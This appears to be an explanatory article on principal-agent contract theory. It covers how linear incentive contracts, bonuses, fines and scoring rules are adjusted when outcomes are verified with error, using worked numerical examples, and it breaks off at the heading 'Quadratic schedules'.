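# Linear incentive contracts when outcomes are verified with error

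## What are linear contracts and imperfect verification?

A linear contract pays an agent a fixed share of a measured result. Sales commissions, sharecropping and revenue-sharing agreements all work roughly this way. Economists study such contracts in principal-agent theory, where one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to take a costly action that the principal cannot see. Verification is imperfect when the principal also cannot see the action's true result and has to rely on an inspection, test or audit that can be wrong.

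Much of the theory of linear contracts assumes that the principal observes the result directly. When payment depends on an inspection instead, it is no longer obvious that a fixed share is the best rule, or how large the share should be.

### The hidden-action problem

The principal first offers the agent a contract that sets a payment for everything she might later observe. (The literature usually calls the principal "she" and the agent "he".) The agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he chooses an action and bears its cost. The result depends partly on his action and partly on luck, and the principal pays what she promised. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) distinguishes this problem of hidden action, or moral hazard, from hidden type, or adverse selection, where the agent has private information about himself, such as his costs.

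Write w for the payment and c(a) for the cost of action a. The agent's expected payoff is E[w | a] − c(a), his average pay under that action minus its cost. If the principal wants him to choose a particular action a*, her contract has to satisfy the incentive constraint:

E[w | a*] − c(a*) ≥ E[w | a] − c(a), for every other action a.

The contract must also leave him at least as well off as refusing it would. For each action, the principal finds the cheapest contract that meets both conditions. She then picks the action that leaves her the most after paying him.

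How hard this is depends on the agent's wealth and his attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent cares only about his average pay. If he also has money of his own, the principal can sell him the project for a fixed price and let him keep whatever it produces. He will then make the choices she would have made. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that paying a risk-neutral agent the whole result minus a constant does at least as well as any other contract, even one that depends on the action itself.

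Theorists therefore add a friction to make the problem worth studying. One common friction is limited liability, the rule that the principal can never pay the agent less than a fixed minimum, here zero. For example, a salesperson usually cannot buy the company or be fined for a bad month. The other is risk aversion, meaning that the agent would give up some average pay for steadier pay. A flat wage is steady but gives him no reason to work, so the principal has to expose him to some risk and compensate him for it.

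### A worked example with perfect verification

In a simple example, an agent can either work or shirk on a project. Working costs him 12 and gives the project a 0.8 probability of success, while shirking costs him nothing and gives it a 0.2 probability. Success is worth 40 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. Both parties are risk neutral, limited liability holds, and for now the principal sees without error whether the project succeeded.

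The principal offers a bonus b for success and nothing for failure, since paying for failure would only make shirking more attractive. The agent works if 0.8b − 12 ≥ 0.2b, which requires b to be at least 20. At 20 he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he then does what the principal prefers. Her expected payment is 0.8 × 20 = 16, which exceeds the cost of the work by 4. This surplus is the agent's rent. The principal keeps 32 − 16 = 16, compared with the 8 she would keep if she paid nothing and let him shirk.

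The rent comes from the agent's option to shirk. Under this contract, a shirker still collects 20 one time in five, or 4 on average, so working must also leave the agent with at least 4 after the cost of work. Laffont and Martimort (2001) show in *The Theory of Incentives I* that, in general, the bonus equals the cost of work divided by the difference between the success probabilities with and without work (12 / 0.6), and the rent equals that bonus times the shirker's chance of success.

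Without limited liability, the rent would vanish, because the principal could pay the agent 16 for success and fine him 4 for failure. The gap is still 20, so the agent still works, but his average pay falls to 12. Selling him the project for 20 would have the same result.

The rent also affects which jobs get done. Suppose success were worth only 25. Work would then add 15 to the expected outcome at a cost of 12, so it would still be worth doing. But the principal would have to pay the agent 16 to work, which would leave her with 4. She would do better to let the agent shirk, which would leave her with 5.

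### The outcome and the reading

So far, the principal has paid for the same thing she values. With an inspection, she still values the outcome, y, which is the true result of the agent's action, but payment can depend only on the reading, s, which is what the inspection shows. The principal's expected payoff becomes E[y | a] − E[w(s) | a], while the agent's is E[w(s) | a] − c(a). The outcome affects the agent's payoff only through the reading.

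A linear contract pays a fixed share of the reading, w(s) = βs, where the slope β is the extra pay for one more unit of the reading. An affine contract adds a fixed payment, which may be negative as long as total pay never falls below zero. In the worked example, the reading equals the outcome, and the bonus of 20 on a success worth 40 is a linear contract with a slope of one half.

Luck and inspection error are easy to confuse. Holmström (2016) models the result in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* as effort plus a random term, which can represent either market conditions or measurement errors. The agent has no reason to care which it is, because he cares only about how his pay depends overall on his action. The principal does have a reason to care, because bad luck worsens the outcome she receives, whereas a bad reading changes only what she pays.

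Here the principal cannot observe the payoff directly and relies only on the inspection. Early papers on noisy monitoring addressed a slightly different question, because they assumed that both parties always observe the payoff. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for imperfect information to improve on contracts that use the payoff alone. In Harris and Raviv's model, the monitor supplies extra evidence about the action.

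An inspection can go wrong in several ways, and four of them matter most for linear contracts:

- Zero-mean error. The reading is the outcome plus an error that averages zero whatever the outcome is. An appraiser who is sometimes high and sometimes low, but right on average, gives an unbiased reading.
- Pass-or-fail mistakes. A good outcome passes with probability t (the true pass rate) and a bad one with probability f (the false pass rate). The gap t − f shows how well the inspection separates them: 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. With any gap below 1, the bonus of 20 no longer gets the agent to work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, study a case from data-driven companies, where employees propose product changes that launch only after passing a noisy online experiment. Launch bonuses there encourage employees to test weak features in the hope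 of a lucky pass.
- A reading that responds too weakly. The gain, g, is how much the average reading moves when effort rises by one unit. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) includes a model of this type, with a signal equal to effort times a constant, plus normal noise.
- Noise whose distribution is unknown. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows the average reading at each level of effort and nothing else about how readings scatter around it.

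These overlap, because a pass-or-fail inspection that makes mistakes also responds too weakly. Moving from a bad outcome to a good one raises the chance of a pass by t − f instead of 1.

### Why "remain optimal" needs care

Linear contracts are not optimal in general, even when outcomes are verified perfectly, so asking whether they remain optimal under imperfect verification starts from a false assumption. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with four actions and six outcomes, in which the principal observes every outcome perfectly. The table shows the probability of each outcome under each action, with the optimal payments in the last row.

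| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| Optimal pay | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The optimal contract gets the agent to take action 3. The expected outcome is 4.99, the expected payment is 2.04, and the principal keeps 2.95. Strangely, the agent earns 3.93 for an outcome of 5, about half that for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2, the best outcome. A salesperson on this contract would have good reason to hide or cancel orders.

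The principal can pay for an outcome of 5 without affecting the agent's choice between actions 3 and 4, because that outcome is equally likely under both. An outcome of 5.2 can come only from action 4, and 5.1 is more likely under action 4 than under action 3, so paying for either would encourage the agent to choose action 4. That action costs him 0.2 more than action 3 and raises the average outcome by only 0.1.

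Linear contracts do badly here. The agent will take action 3 only if his share is at least 67 percent, which leaves the principal 1.63. She does better by offering a share of zero and keeping the 2.01 that action 1 produces for free. The best affine contract pays 67 percent of whatever exceeds 1 and leaves her 2.31, well short of 2.95. Dütting and colleagues proved that with n actions the optimal contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best linear one. In the examples they use to approach that limit, every action leads to its own outcome with certainty, so noise doesn't cause the loss.

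With only two outcomes the difficulty mostly disappears, because two points always lie on a line and every contract is therefore affine. If the bad outcome is worth zero, the best contract pays nothing for it and is linear. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) relies on this simplification. If the bad outcome is worth something, the fixed part of the contract can still matter. In another example from Dütting and colleagues, with outcomes of 1 and 3, the best linear contract earns the principal 1 and the best affine one earns her 5/3. The same reasoning applies to readings. A pass-or-fail inspection has two readings, so the principal has to choose the size of the bonus but not the shape of the contract. The shape is in question only when there are at least three possible readings.

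Theorists have nonetheless derived linear contracts as optimal in four settings:

- Risk aversion with normal noise: Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that linear pay is best for a risk-averse agent who can keep adjusting his effort as results come in.
- Private information: when the agent knows something about his own costs that the principal does not, she can sometimes do as well as possible by letting him choose from a menu of linear contracts, a device that Laffont and Martimort cover in their textbook.
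- Unknown noise: if the principal knows the cost and the average result of each action but not the full distribution, a linear contract gives her the best guarantee.
- Unknown actions: Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a linear contract also gives the best guarantee when the agent may have options the principal has never heard of.

"Optimal" has two meanings across these settings. In the settings with risk aversion and private information, the principal knows the relevant probabilities, and the optimal contract maximizes her expected payoff. In the settings with unknown noise and unknown actions, she ranks contracts by their worst-case guarantee, which is the lowest expected payoff a contract gives her over everything she considers possible.

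*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the best linear contract earns the principal less than the optimal contract. The outcomes are 0, 1 and 7. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. A principal who knows all this should pay 3 for an outcome of 7 and nothing for anything else. The agent then chooses high effort, and the principal keeps 3.5 on average, compared with 3 under the best linear contract.

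Now suppose the principal knows only the costs and that the average outcomes are 0, 4 and 6. Moderate effort might then yield 7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise, which also averages 4. The nonlinear contract that pays 3 for a 7 is optimal when she knows the probabilities, but in this case it would lead the agent to switch to moderate effort, and she would keep about 2.29. Under a linear contract with a slope of one half, the expected payment depends only on the average outcome, so she earns 3 in either case, and no other contract can guarantee her more.

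When inspection is imperfect, the principal may also not know how the inspector errs. She can look for the best contract at given error rates if she knows t and f, but if she knows only that the readings are right on average, she has to choose the contract with the best guarantee.

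## How should a reward be rescaled when the inspector makes mistakes?

A principal who knows how often inspections are wrong can compensate by paying more for a good inspection result. If the agent is risk-neutral and the inspection is pass-or-fail, she divides the bonus that would work under perfect verification by t − f, the difference between the pass rates for good and bad outcomes.

To see why, let q be the probability of a good outcome. A project can pass because it is good and the inspector recognizes this, which happens with probability qt. It can also pass because it is bad and the inspector makes a mistake, which happens with probability (1 − q)f. The total is f + q(t − f). In the earlier worked example, working costs the agent 12 and raises q from 0.2 to 0.8. It therefore raises his chance of passing by 0.6(t − f), and he works only if the bonus b satisfies:

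b × 0.6(t − f) ≥ 12, or b ≥ 20 / (t − f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gap between them is 0.8 and the bonus must rise from 20 to 25. An agent who works passes 74 percent of the time, so his expected pay is 18.5. The principal keeps 13.5, compared with 16 under perfect verification and 8 if she pays nothing and lets him shirk.

If the bonus stayed at 20, the agent would earn 2.8 after his costs by working and 5.2 by shirking, since 26 percent of a shirker's projects pass. He would therefore shirk, and the principal would pay 5.2 on average for projects worth 8, which is worse for her than offering no bonus.

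With t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the bonus rises to 50, which is more than a success is worth. The agent's expected pay is 31 and the principal keeps 1, so she is again better off paying nothing. If the error rate is the same for good and bad projects, she is indifferent between paying for work and paying nothing when that rate is 2/9, or about 22 percent. The bonus is then 36, the expected pay is 24, and she keeps 8 either way. Above that rate the inspector is not worth using, even if he is right slightly more than 75 percent of the time.

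### Why false passes are expensive

Both kinds of mistake shrink the gap and push up the bonus, but only false passes raise the principal's expected payment. The agent receives bt on average for a good outcome and bf for a bad one. Once b equals 20 / (t − f), the difference between the two is always 20, which is what makes him work. But he also receives 20f / (t − f) for a bad outcome, where under perfect verification he would receive nothing. His total expected pay is:

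16 + 20f / (t − f).

The second term works like a fixed wage that the principal never wanted to pay. Although the contract is linear in the inspector's reading, the agent's expected pay is affine in the true outcome.

| True pass rate t | False pass rate f | Gap | Bonus | Expected pay | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 25 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
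| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 25 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50 | 31 | 19 | 1 |

Three of these inspectors have a gap of 0.8 and need the same bonus of 25, but the principal keeps between 11 and 16 depending on the inspector. The very strict inspector, who fails half of all good projects but never passes a bad one, costs her no more than a perfect one, because the agent gets 40 for a pass instead of 20 but passes half as often. A risk-averse agent would not be indifferent between the two. The gap determines the required bonus, while the ratio of f to t determines how much rent the agent collects. In this example, paying for work is worthwhile as long as f is at most 2/7 of t.

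The extra rent exists only because of limited liability. If the principal could fine the agent, at t = 0.7 and f = 0.3 she could pay him 31 for a pass and charge him 19 for a fail. The difference is still 50, so he still works, but his expected pay is 12 and the principal keeps 20, the same as she would with a perfect inspector and no limited liability. When both parties are risk neutral and fines are possible, inspection errors don't reduce what the principal keeps.

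Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, use the same calculation to decide who should check whose work in a research team. In their model, each member investigates a different question with two possible answers. The principal knows the answer to only one question, so she checks a member by seeing whether his answer matches hers, which is informative because nearby questions tend to have the same answer. At distance d, a member who works matches with probability ½(1 + e^(−λd)), where λ measures how quickly the resemblance fades, and one who shirks and guesses matches half the time. If work costs c, the bonus for a match has to be 2c·e^(λd), and expected pay is c(1 + e^(λd)).

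Here, a false pass occurs when an agent who shirks produces a match by luck. The rent created by false passes, c·e^(λd), grows exponentially with the distance d. At a distance where working raises the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.75, the agent's expected pay is 3c. At twice that distance, it is 5c. Ichihashi and colleagues conclude that the principal should herself check only the agent closest to her own expertise, then use that agent's answer to check the next one along, so that every comparison is over a short distance.

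### The same correction in law

Legal scholars and economists have long studied this problem for penalties instead of rewards. If an offender causes harm h and the authorities catch him with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Someone who causes harm of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of being caught should pay 400 if caught. He will then commit the act only if he gains more from it than others lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Economists then largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that fines should exceed the harm whenever conviction is uncertain. He saw this as the justification for triple damages.

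Dividing by the detection probability is the same as dividing by t − f when there are no false readings against the innocent. It also has a similar limit, because a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell note that if h/p is more than that, the best available fine is the largest possible one.

Courts also convict innocent people, however. In 1986 the economist Ivan Png analyzed what should happen when they make both kinds of mistake. Suppose the authorities examine a fraction p of people, acquit a share A of the guilty ones, and convict a share C of the innocent ones. Committing the offense then raises a person's chance of paying the fine by p(1 − A − C). The expected penalty for offending matches the harm only if the fine is:

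h / [p(1 − A − C)].

The term 1 − A − C is the gap between the conviction rates of the guilty and the innocent, so it corresponds to t − f. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because people have less reason to obey the law if they may be punished anyway.

If the harm is 100, the authorities examine half of all people, and each error rate is 10 percent, the fine should be 250. A guilty person then expects to pay 112.5 and an innocent one 12.5, so the difference equals the harm. But the expected fine of 12.5 discourages innocent people from taking part in the activity. If the offense is careless driving, some careful drivers will stop driving. *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, by Chakraborty and McAfee, credits Png with showing that getting people to act in society's interest therefore takes a subsidy as well as a penalty. In this example, a subsidy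 of 12.5 for everyone who takes part would offset an innocent person's expected fine.

When an inspector makes false readings, innocent people lose money if the contract uses fines, and shirkers are paid if it uses bonuses. A government can repay the people it wrongly fined, but a principal who faces limited liability cannot recover bonuses from shirkers.

### More than two outcomes

When a project has more than two possible outcomes, errors can also change the shape of the contract the agent effectively faces.

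The general calculation uses an error matrix, M. It has a row for each true outcome and a column for each reading, and each entry is the probability of that reading given that outcome. If w is the list of payments for each reading, the agent's expected pay for each outcome is Mw. To reproduce a schedule v that she would have used under perfect verification, the principal has to find payments that solve:

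Mw = v.

A risk-neutral agent paid according to the solution will behave exactly as he would have under v, whatever his costs and options. The principal often needs less than this. If she knows what the agent can do and wants one particular action, she only has to make that action attractive enough, as in the example with the bonus of 25. Reproducing all of v matters when she doesn't know his costs or options and chose v partly for that reason.

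Chakraborty and McAfee studied this equation for a regulator who wants to charge drivers for the danger they cause but measures their speed with error. They proved that the regulator can use every possible schedule without adjustment only if the measurements contain no error. Some schedules can still work unadjusted when there is error, and linear ones do so more easily than most. If the principal pays βs for a reading of s, the agent's expected pay for an outcome of y is β times the average reading at y. Expected pay is therefore affine in the outcome whenever the average reading is, and linear if the average reading is proportional to the outcome.

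A linear contract needs no correction if the reading is unbiased, but a nonlinear one does. Suppose a regulator sets the fine equal to the square of the number of miles per hour over the limit, and a car is going 10 over. If the measuring device is equally likely to show 5 or 15, the average fine is 125 instead of 100. A fine proportional to the excess speed would be right on average. If the average reading rises by only half a unit for each unit of outcome, a linear contract still works, but the principal has to double its slope. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the same rule means dividing the reward by t − f.

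*Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) gives an example of a nonlinear contract that depends on seeing the truth. An investor pays an expert to research the state of the market. If the investor eventually learns the true state, her best contract pays the expert only when his report matches it. If she sees only the value of her portfolio, which equals the value of the advice plus an error that averages zero, she cannot tell whether the report matched. Shao and Fang design a different contract for that case and show that it is approximately as good as the best one that leads to honest reports.

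The condition on the average reading can easily fail. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, and the inspector reads 0 and 2 correctly but reads half of the 1s as 0s. The average readings are 0, 0.5 and 2, which do not lie on a straight line when plotted against the outcomes. The table shows what the agent expects to earn for each outcome under a linear contract with slope α, and under a corrected contract that pays 0, 2α and 2α for readings of 0, 1 and 2.

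| True outcome | Chance of reading 0 | Chance of reading 1 | Chance of reading 2 | Expected pay, linear in the reading | Expected pay, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | α/2 | α |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2α | 2α |

The corrected contract makes the reward linear in the outcome again, but not in the reading. It pays the same for readings of 1 and 2, so it looks like a pass-mark contract, although it is used for a different reason.

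If the principal keeps the uncorrected linear contract, the agent has a reason to gamble. Suppose he can use a safe method that always produces 1, or a risky one that costs him the same and produces 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The safe method is better for the principal, with an average outcome of 1 instead of 0.6. But the agent expects to earn 0.5α from the safe method and 0.6α from the risky one, because the inspector misses many of the 1s. Under the corrected contract he expects α and 0.6α, so he chooses the safe method.

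### When no correction exists, or the agent would have to pay

Sometimes no set of payments can solve Mw = v. For example, if two outcomes produce the same readings with the same probabilities, no contract can reward them differently. Chakraborty and McAfee proved that a solution exists exactly when the schedule v pays the same on average for any two lotteries over outcomes that lead to the same distribution of readings.

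This test is hard to meet when there are more outcomes than readings, but a linear schedule may still meet it. Suppose a pass-or-fail inspection passes outcomes of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each extra unit of outcome raises the chance of passing by 0.4, so the principal can reproduce the incentives of a linear schedule that pays α per unit by paying a bonus of α/0.4 for a pass. She could not reproduce a schedule that rewards only an outcome of 2, because any bonus for passing would also reward an outcome of 1. If the pass rates were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, she could not reproduce the linear schedule either, because the inspection would not distinguish 0 from 1.

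In other cases a solution exists, but some of the payments are negative. To reproduce the original contract exactly at t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, with an expected payment of 20 for a good outcome and zero for a bad one, the principal would have to pay 22.5 for a pass and charge 2.5 for a fail. Limited liability rules out the charge. She can instead add 2.5 to both payments, so that the agent gets the earlier bonus of 25 for a pass and nothing for a fail. This leaves his incentives unchanged but raises his expected pay by 2.5, whatever he does.

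Errors that overstate the outcome tend to cause this problem. If the inspector in the three-outcome example reads every 1 correctly but mistakes half of the 0s for 1s, the corrected payments are −α, α and 2α. Adding α to each so that none is negative gives 0, 2α and 3α, and the agent then receives α more on average than the principal intended, whatever he does. In the earlier case, where the inspector mistook 1s for 0s, no corrected payment was negative, so the agent received nothing extra.

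### Why paying for the best estimate weakens incentives

A principal who pays for her best estimate of the outcome, rather than for the noisy reading itself, will give the agent too little reason to work if she keeps the same slope. She might prefer to pay for the estimate because, when an appraiser reports an unusually high value, part of the excess is probably error and it seems reasonable to discount it.

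Suppose the outcome has an average of μ when the agent does what the principal wants, and the reading equals the outcome plus an independent error that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate after seeing a reading of s, known as the posterior mean, is:

μ + ρ(s − μ), where ρ = Var(outcome) / [Var(outcome) + Var(error)].

The fraction ρ is the reading's reliability. If the standard deviation is 20 for outcomes and 10 for errors, then ρ is 400/500, or 0.8. If the average outcome is 100, a reading of 120 gives an estimate of 116.

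When the agent raises the true outcome by one unit, the average reading also rises by one unit, but the estimate rises by only ρ, the reliability. If ρ is 0.8, a contract that pays him half of the estimate gives him only 0.4 for each extra unit. To restore the original incentive of 0.5, the principal has to divide the slope β by ρ and pay him 0.625 of the estimate. Since β/ρ times the estimate equals β times the raw reading plus a constant, she can provide the same incentive by paying him β times the raw reading.

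This does not depend on the agent's attitude to risk, which can be a separate reason to choose a smaller slope when readings are noisy.

In the pass-or-fail example, paying the agent half the estimated value of the project does not get him to work. At t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, if he works, the expected value of a project is 38.9 after a pass and 12.3 after a fail. Half of these amounts is 19.5 and 6.2, and his average pay is 16, the same as under perfect verification. But he will shirk, because shirking gives him 9.6 on average, while working leaves him with 4 after the cost of his effort. The reliability of this inspection (here, the squared correlation between outcomes and readings) is 0.53, so the slope has to rise from 0.5 to 0.94. The payments then become 36.6 and 11.6, a difference of 25. The principal can subtract 11.6 from both to get back to the cheaper contract that pays 25 for a pass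 and nothing for a fail.

Courts face the same choice when they measure harm with error. Rasmusen (1995) argues that they should moderate extreme awards, since measurements far from the average tend to contain large errors. This makes awards more accurate, but a defendant who causes an extra dollar of harm then expects to pay less than an extra dollar. By contrast, lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *ECON 522* state that random errors in damages don't affect how careful people are, because only expected damages matter. This holds only if damages are right on average for each true level of harm. Moderated awards can be right on average across all cases without meeting this condition, since they are too low for serious harms and too high for minor ones.

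### Forecasts and unknown error rates

The same correction appears in work on forecasting. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on his prediction and the outcome. Under a strictly proper rule, he gets his highest expected score only if he reports the probability he believes. The Brier score is strictly proper and can take the form 1 − (r − y)², where r is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

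If an imperfect record determines the score, the forecaster will predict the record instead of the event. Suppose the record is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, and he thinks the event has a probability of 0.9. By his estimate, the record will show the event with probability 0.82, so forecasting 0.82 maximizes his expected score.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for this by scoring the forecaster on a weighted difference between the score he would get if the event happened and the score he would get if it did not. Let S₁ and S₀ be those two scores. In this section's notation, where t and f are the chances that the record shows an event that did happen and one that did not, he receives:

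- [(1 − f)S₁ − (1 − t)S₀] / (t − f) if the record shows the event
- [tS₀ − fS₁] / (t − f) if it does not.

For a forecast of 0.9, the ordinary Brier score is 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it does not. If the inspector is wrong 10 percent of the time, the corrected score is 1.09 when the inspector reports that the event happened and 0.09 otherwise. If the event did happen, the forecaster gets 1.09 nine times out of ten and 0.09 the rest of the time, which averages 0.99. If it did not happen, the average is 0.19. These averages match the ordinary scores, so honest forecasting is optimal again.

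If S₁ is 20 and S₀ is zero, these formulas give the payments of 22.5 and −2.5 from the earlier example. In a contract, the principal can add a constant to avoid the negative payment. Corrected forecast scores can also be negative. For example, a forecast of 0.95 scores slightly below zero if the record shows that the event did not happen. Any adjustment to these scores must not vary with the forecast, because that would change what the forecaster wants to report. Liu and Chen also show that the corrected scores become more volatile as t − f shrinks, and the formula is undefined when the two rates are equal.

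These corrections all require the principal to know the error rates. Liu and Chen show that she can sometimes estimate them without seeing the truth, by getting several reports on the same questions. She measures how often a single report is yes, how often two reports on the same question are both yes, and how often three are all yes. These three numbers determine both error rates if she also knows whether yes or no is the more common true answer. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, a 2019 paper on combining forecasts, uses the same approach. Under its assumptions, the estimated rates approach the true ones as the numbers of forecasters and events grow.

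The method assumes that the reports' errors are independent given the true answer. If three inspectors tend to make the same mistakes, they will often agree, and the principal will overestimate their accuracy.

In the worked example, underestimating the error rate costs the principal more than overestimating it. If she believes the rate is 10 percent when it is really 15 percent, she will offer a bonus of 25 when the agent needs about 28.6. He will shirk, some of his projects will pass anyway, and she will keep 0.75 instead of 11.7. If she believes the rate is 15 percent when it is really 10 percent, she will overpay, but the agent will work and she will keep 10.9 instead of 13.5. A principal who is unsure of the error rates should usually set the bonus somewhat above the level her best guess implies.

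## Can noise be harmless when the agent has private information?

The corrections in the previous section require the principal to know how often the inspector errs. When the agent has private information about his costs, she can sometimes know much less about the errors and instead offer him several affine contracts to choose from. If both parties are risk neutral and the reading is right on average, this gives her the same expected payoff as perfect verification in a large class of cases. The slopes of the contracts don't depend on how noisy the reading is.

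In the simplest case, the agent cannot change his costs. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, describe a government that wants a firm to produce more if its costs are low, but only the firm knows its costs. If audits are free, the government can ask the firm to report its costs, set the quantity accordingly, and then reimburse the audited costs. The firm has nothing to gain from lying because it expects to break even whatever it reports, even if audits contain errors, as long as the errors average zero.

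Full reimbursement works less well when the firm can reduce its costs through effort, because a fully reimbursed firm has no reason to make that effort.

### Regulating a firm through its costs

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) study this harder problem. Only the firm knows its innate cost θ. It can lower the cost by e through effort, which its managers dislike. The government sees the final cost, C = θ − e, but cannot tell whether a high cost comes from a difficult project or a lack of effort. It reimburses C and pays a fee on top. In *Payoff Implications of Incentive Contracting*, Garrett (2020) uses a simpler version in which the government buys a single unit and wants to minimize its total payment.

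For example, suppose θ is uniformly distributed between 100 and 110, and effort e causes the firm inconvenience of e²/20. The efficient effort is 10, which saves 10 and causes inconvenience of 5.

Two familiar contracts do badly here. A cost-plus contract only reimburses costs, so firms make no effort and the government pays 105 on average. Under a fixed-price contract, every firm makes the efficient effort, but the government still pays 105 because a lower price would not attract the firm with an innate cost of 110. The firms keep all the savings.

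The best contract is a compromise between these. A low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and take things easy, so the government has to leave it some profit to stop it from doing so. That profit shrinks if the government expects less effort from high-cost firms. In this example, it should aim for an effort of 110 − θ, which it can get by paying a fee of:

T(C) = (110 − C)²/40.

| Innate cost | Effort | Resulting cost | Fee | Loss of fee per extra unit of cost | Firm's profit |
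|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 105 | 5 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 110 | 0 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government now pays 103.33 on average, a saving of 1.67, and the firms' average profit is also 1.67. Garrett proves that when innate costs are uniformly distributed, as they are here, the government gains at least as much from the best contract as the firm does, whatever the firm's disutility of effort.

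If the government saw costs perfectly, it could also get the same result with a cruder contract. A firm that reports an innate cost of 105 would receive 2.5 if its cost was exactly 100 and pay a large fine otherwise. Caillaud and colleagues call this a "knife-edged" mechanism and note that it fails once there are accounting errors, because an honest firm would then keep missing its target. The fee schedule T penalizes misses less harshly, but because it is curved, errors still change the average payment.

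### Replacing a curve with its tangents

A smaller example shows how to deal with the curve. A buyer pays a supplier for quality x, which costs the supplier x³/(3θ) to provide, where θ is his skill. Only he knows θ. With perfect verification the buyer would like to pay:

T(x) = x²/2.

At quality x, an extra unit of quality then earns the supplier x and costs him x²/θ, so he chooses a quality equal to his skill, x = θ. A supplier with skill 3 provides quality 3 and receives 4.5.

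If the reading is equally likely to be one too high or one too low and the buyer applies T to it, this supplier gets 2 for a reading of 2 and 8 for a reading of 4. The average is 5, so the buyer overpays by 0.5. She could instead use the tangent to the curve at x = 3, which is 3x − 4.5. The supplier then gets 1.5 or 7.5, which averages to the intended 4.5.

She doesn't know that his skill is 3, so she can't choose the line for him, but she can offer the tangent at every point and let him choose. The table shows what suppliers of different skill expect to earn after costs under three of these lines, if each provides the quality that is best for him under that line.

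| Supplier's skill | x − 0.5 | 2x − 2 | 3x − 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.17** | −0.11 | −1.04 |
| 2 | 0.44 | **0.67** | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.27 | **1.50** |

Each supplier does best with the line meant for him because T is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as x rises. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the best-paying line at any quality is the one that touches the curve there, and it pays exactly T(x). Choosing a line and a quality therefore gives the supplier the same opportunities as choosing a quality under T.

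Unbiased error does not affect this argument, because a linear contract pays the same on average with or without it. The same menu works for any unbiased noise, and the principal needs to know only that the noise is unbiased. Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992) call this "universal implementation" in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*.

The government in the earlier example can do the same with its fee schedule. A firm with an innate cost of 105 chooses a contract that pays a fee of 2.5 if the cost is 100, minus half of any overrun or plus half of any saving. A firm with an innate cost of 100 chooses what is effectively a fixed price. If the accounts become less accurate, the firms' fees vary more, but the government has no reason to change the shares of overruns and savings.

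The literature calls such a set of contracts a menu of linear contracts, although each contract includes a fixed payment and is therefore affine. *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987) extends the idea to firms that compete for a project. The winner again gets a linear contract, and bears a smaller share of overruns if it announced a higher expected cost. Its fixed payment rises with the second-lowest announced cost.

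A government that is reluctant to offer infinitely many contracts can do nearly as well with two. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) recounts a 2003 result by the economist William Rogerson: with uniform innate costs and quadratic disutility of effort, a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement achieves three quarters of the gain from the full menu. In the earlier example, the government would offer a fixed price of 100 or cost reimbursement. Firms with innate costs up to 105 would take the fixed price, and the government would save 1.25 on average, compared with 1.67 under the full menu. This short menu is also immune to unbiased errors, since the fixed price doesn't depend on measured cost and cost reimbursement repays it in full.

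### Quadratic schedules

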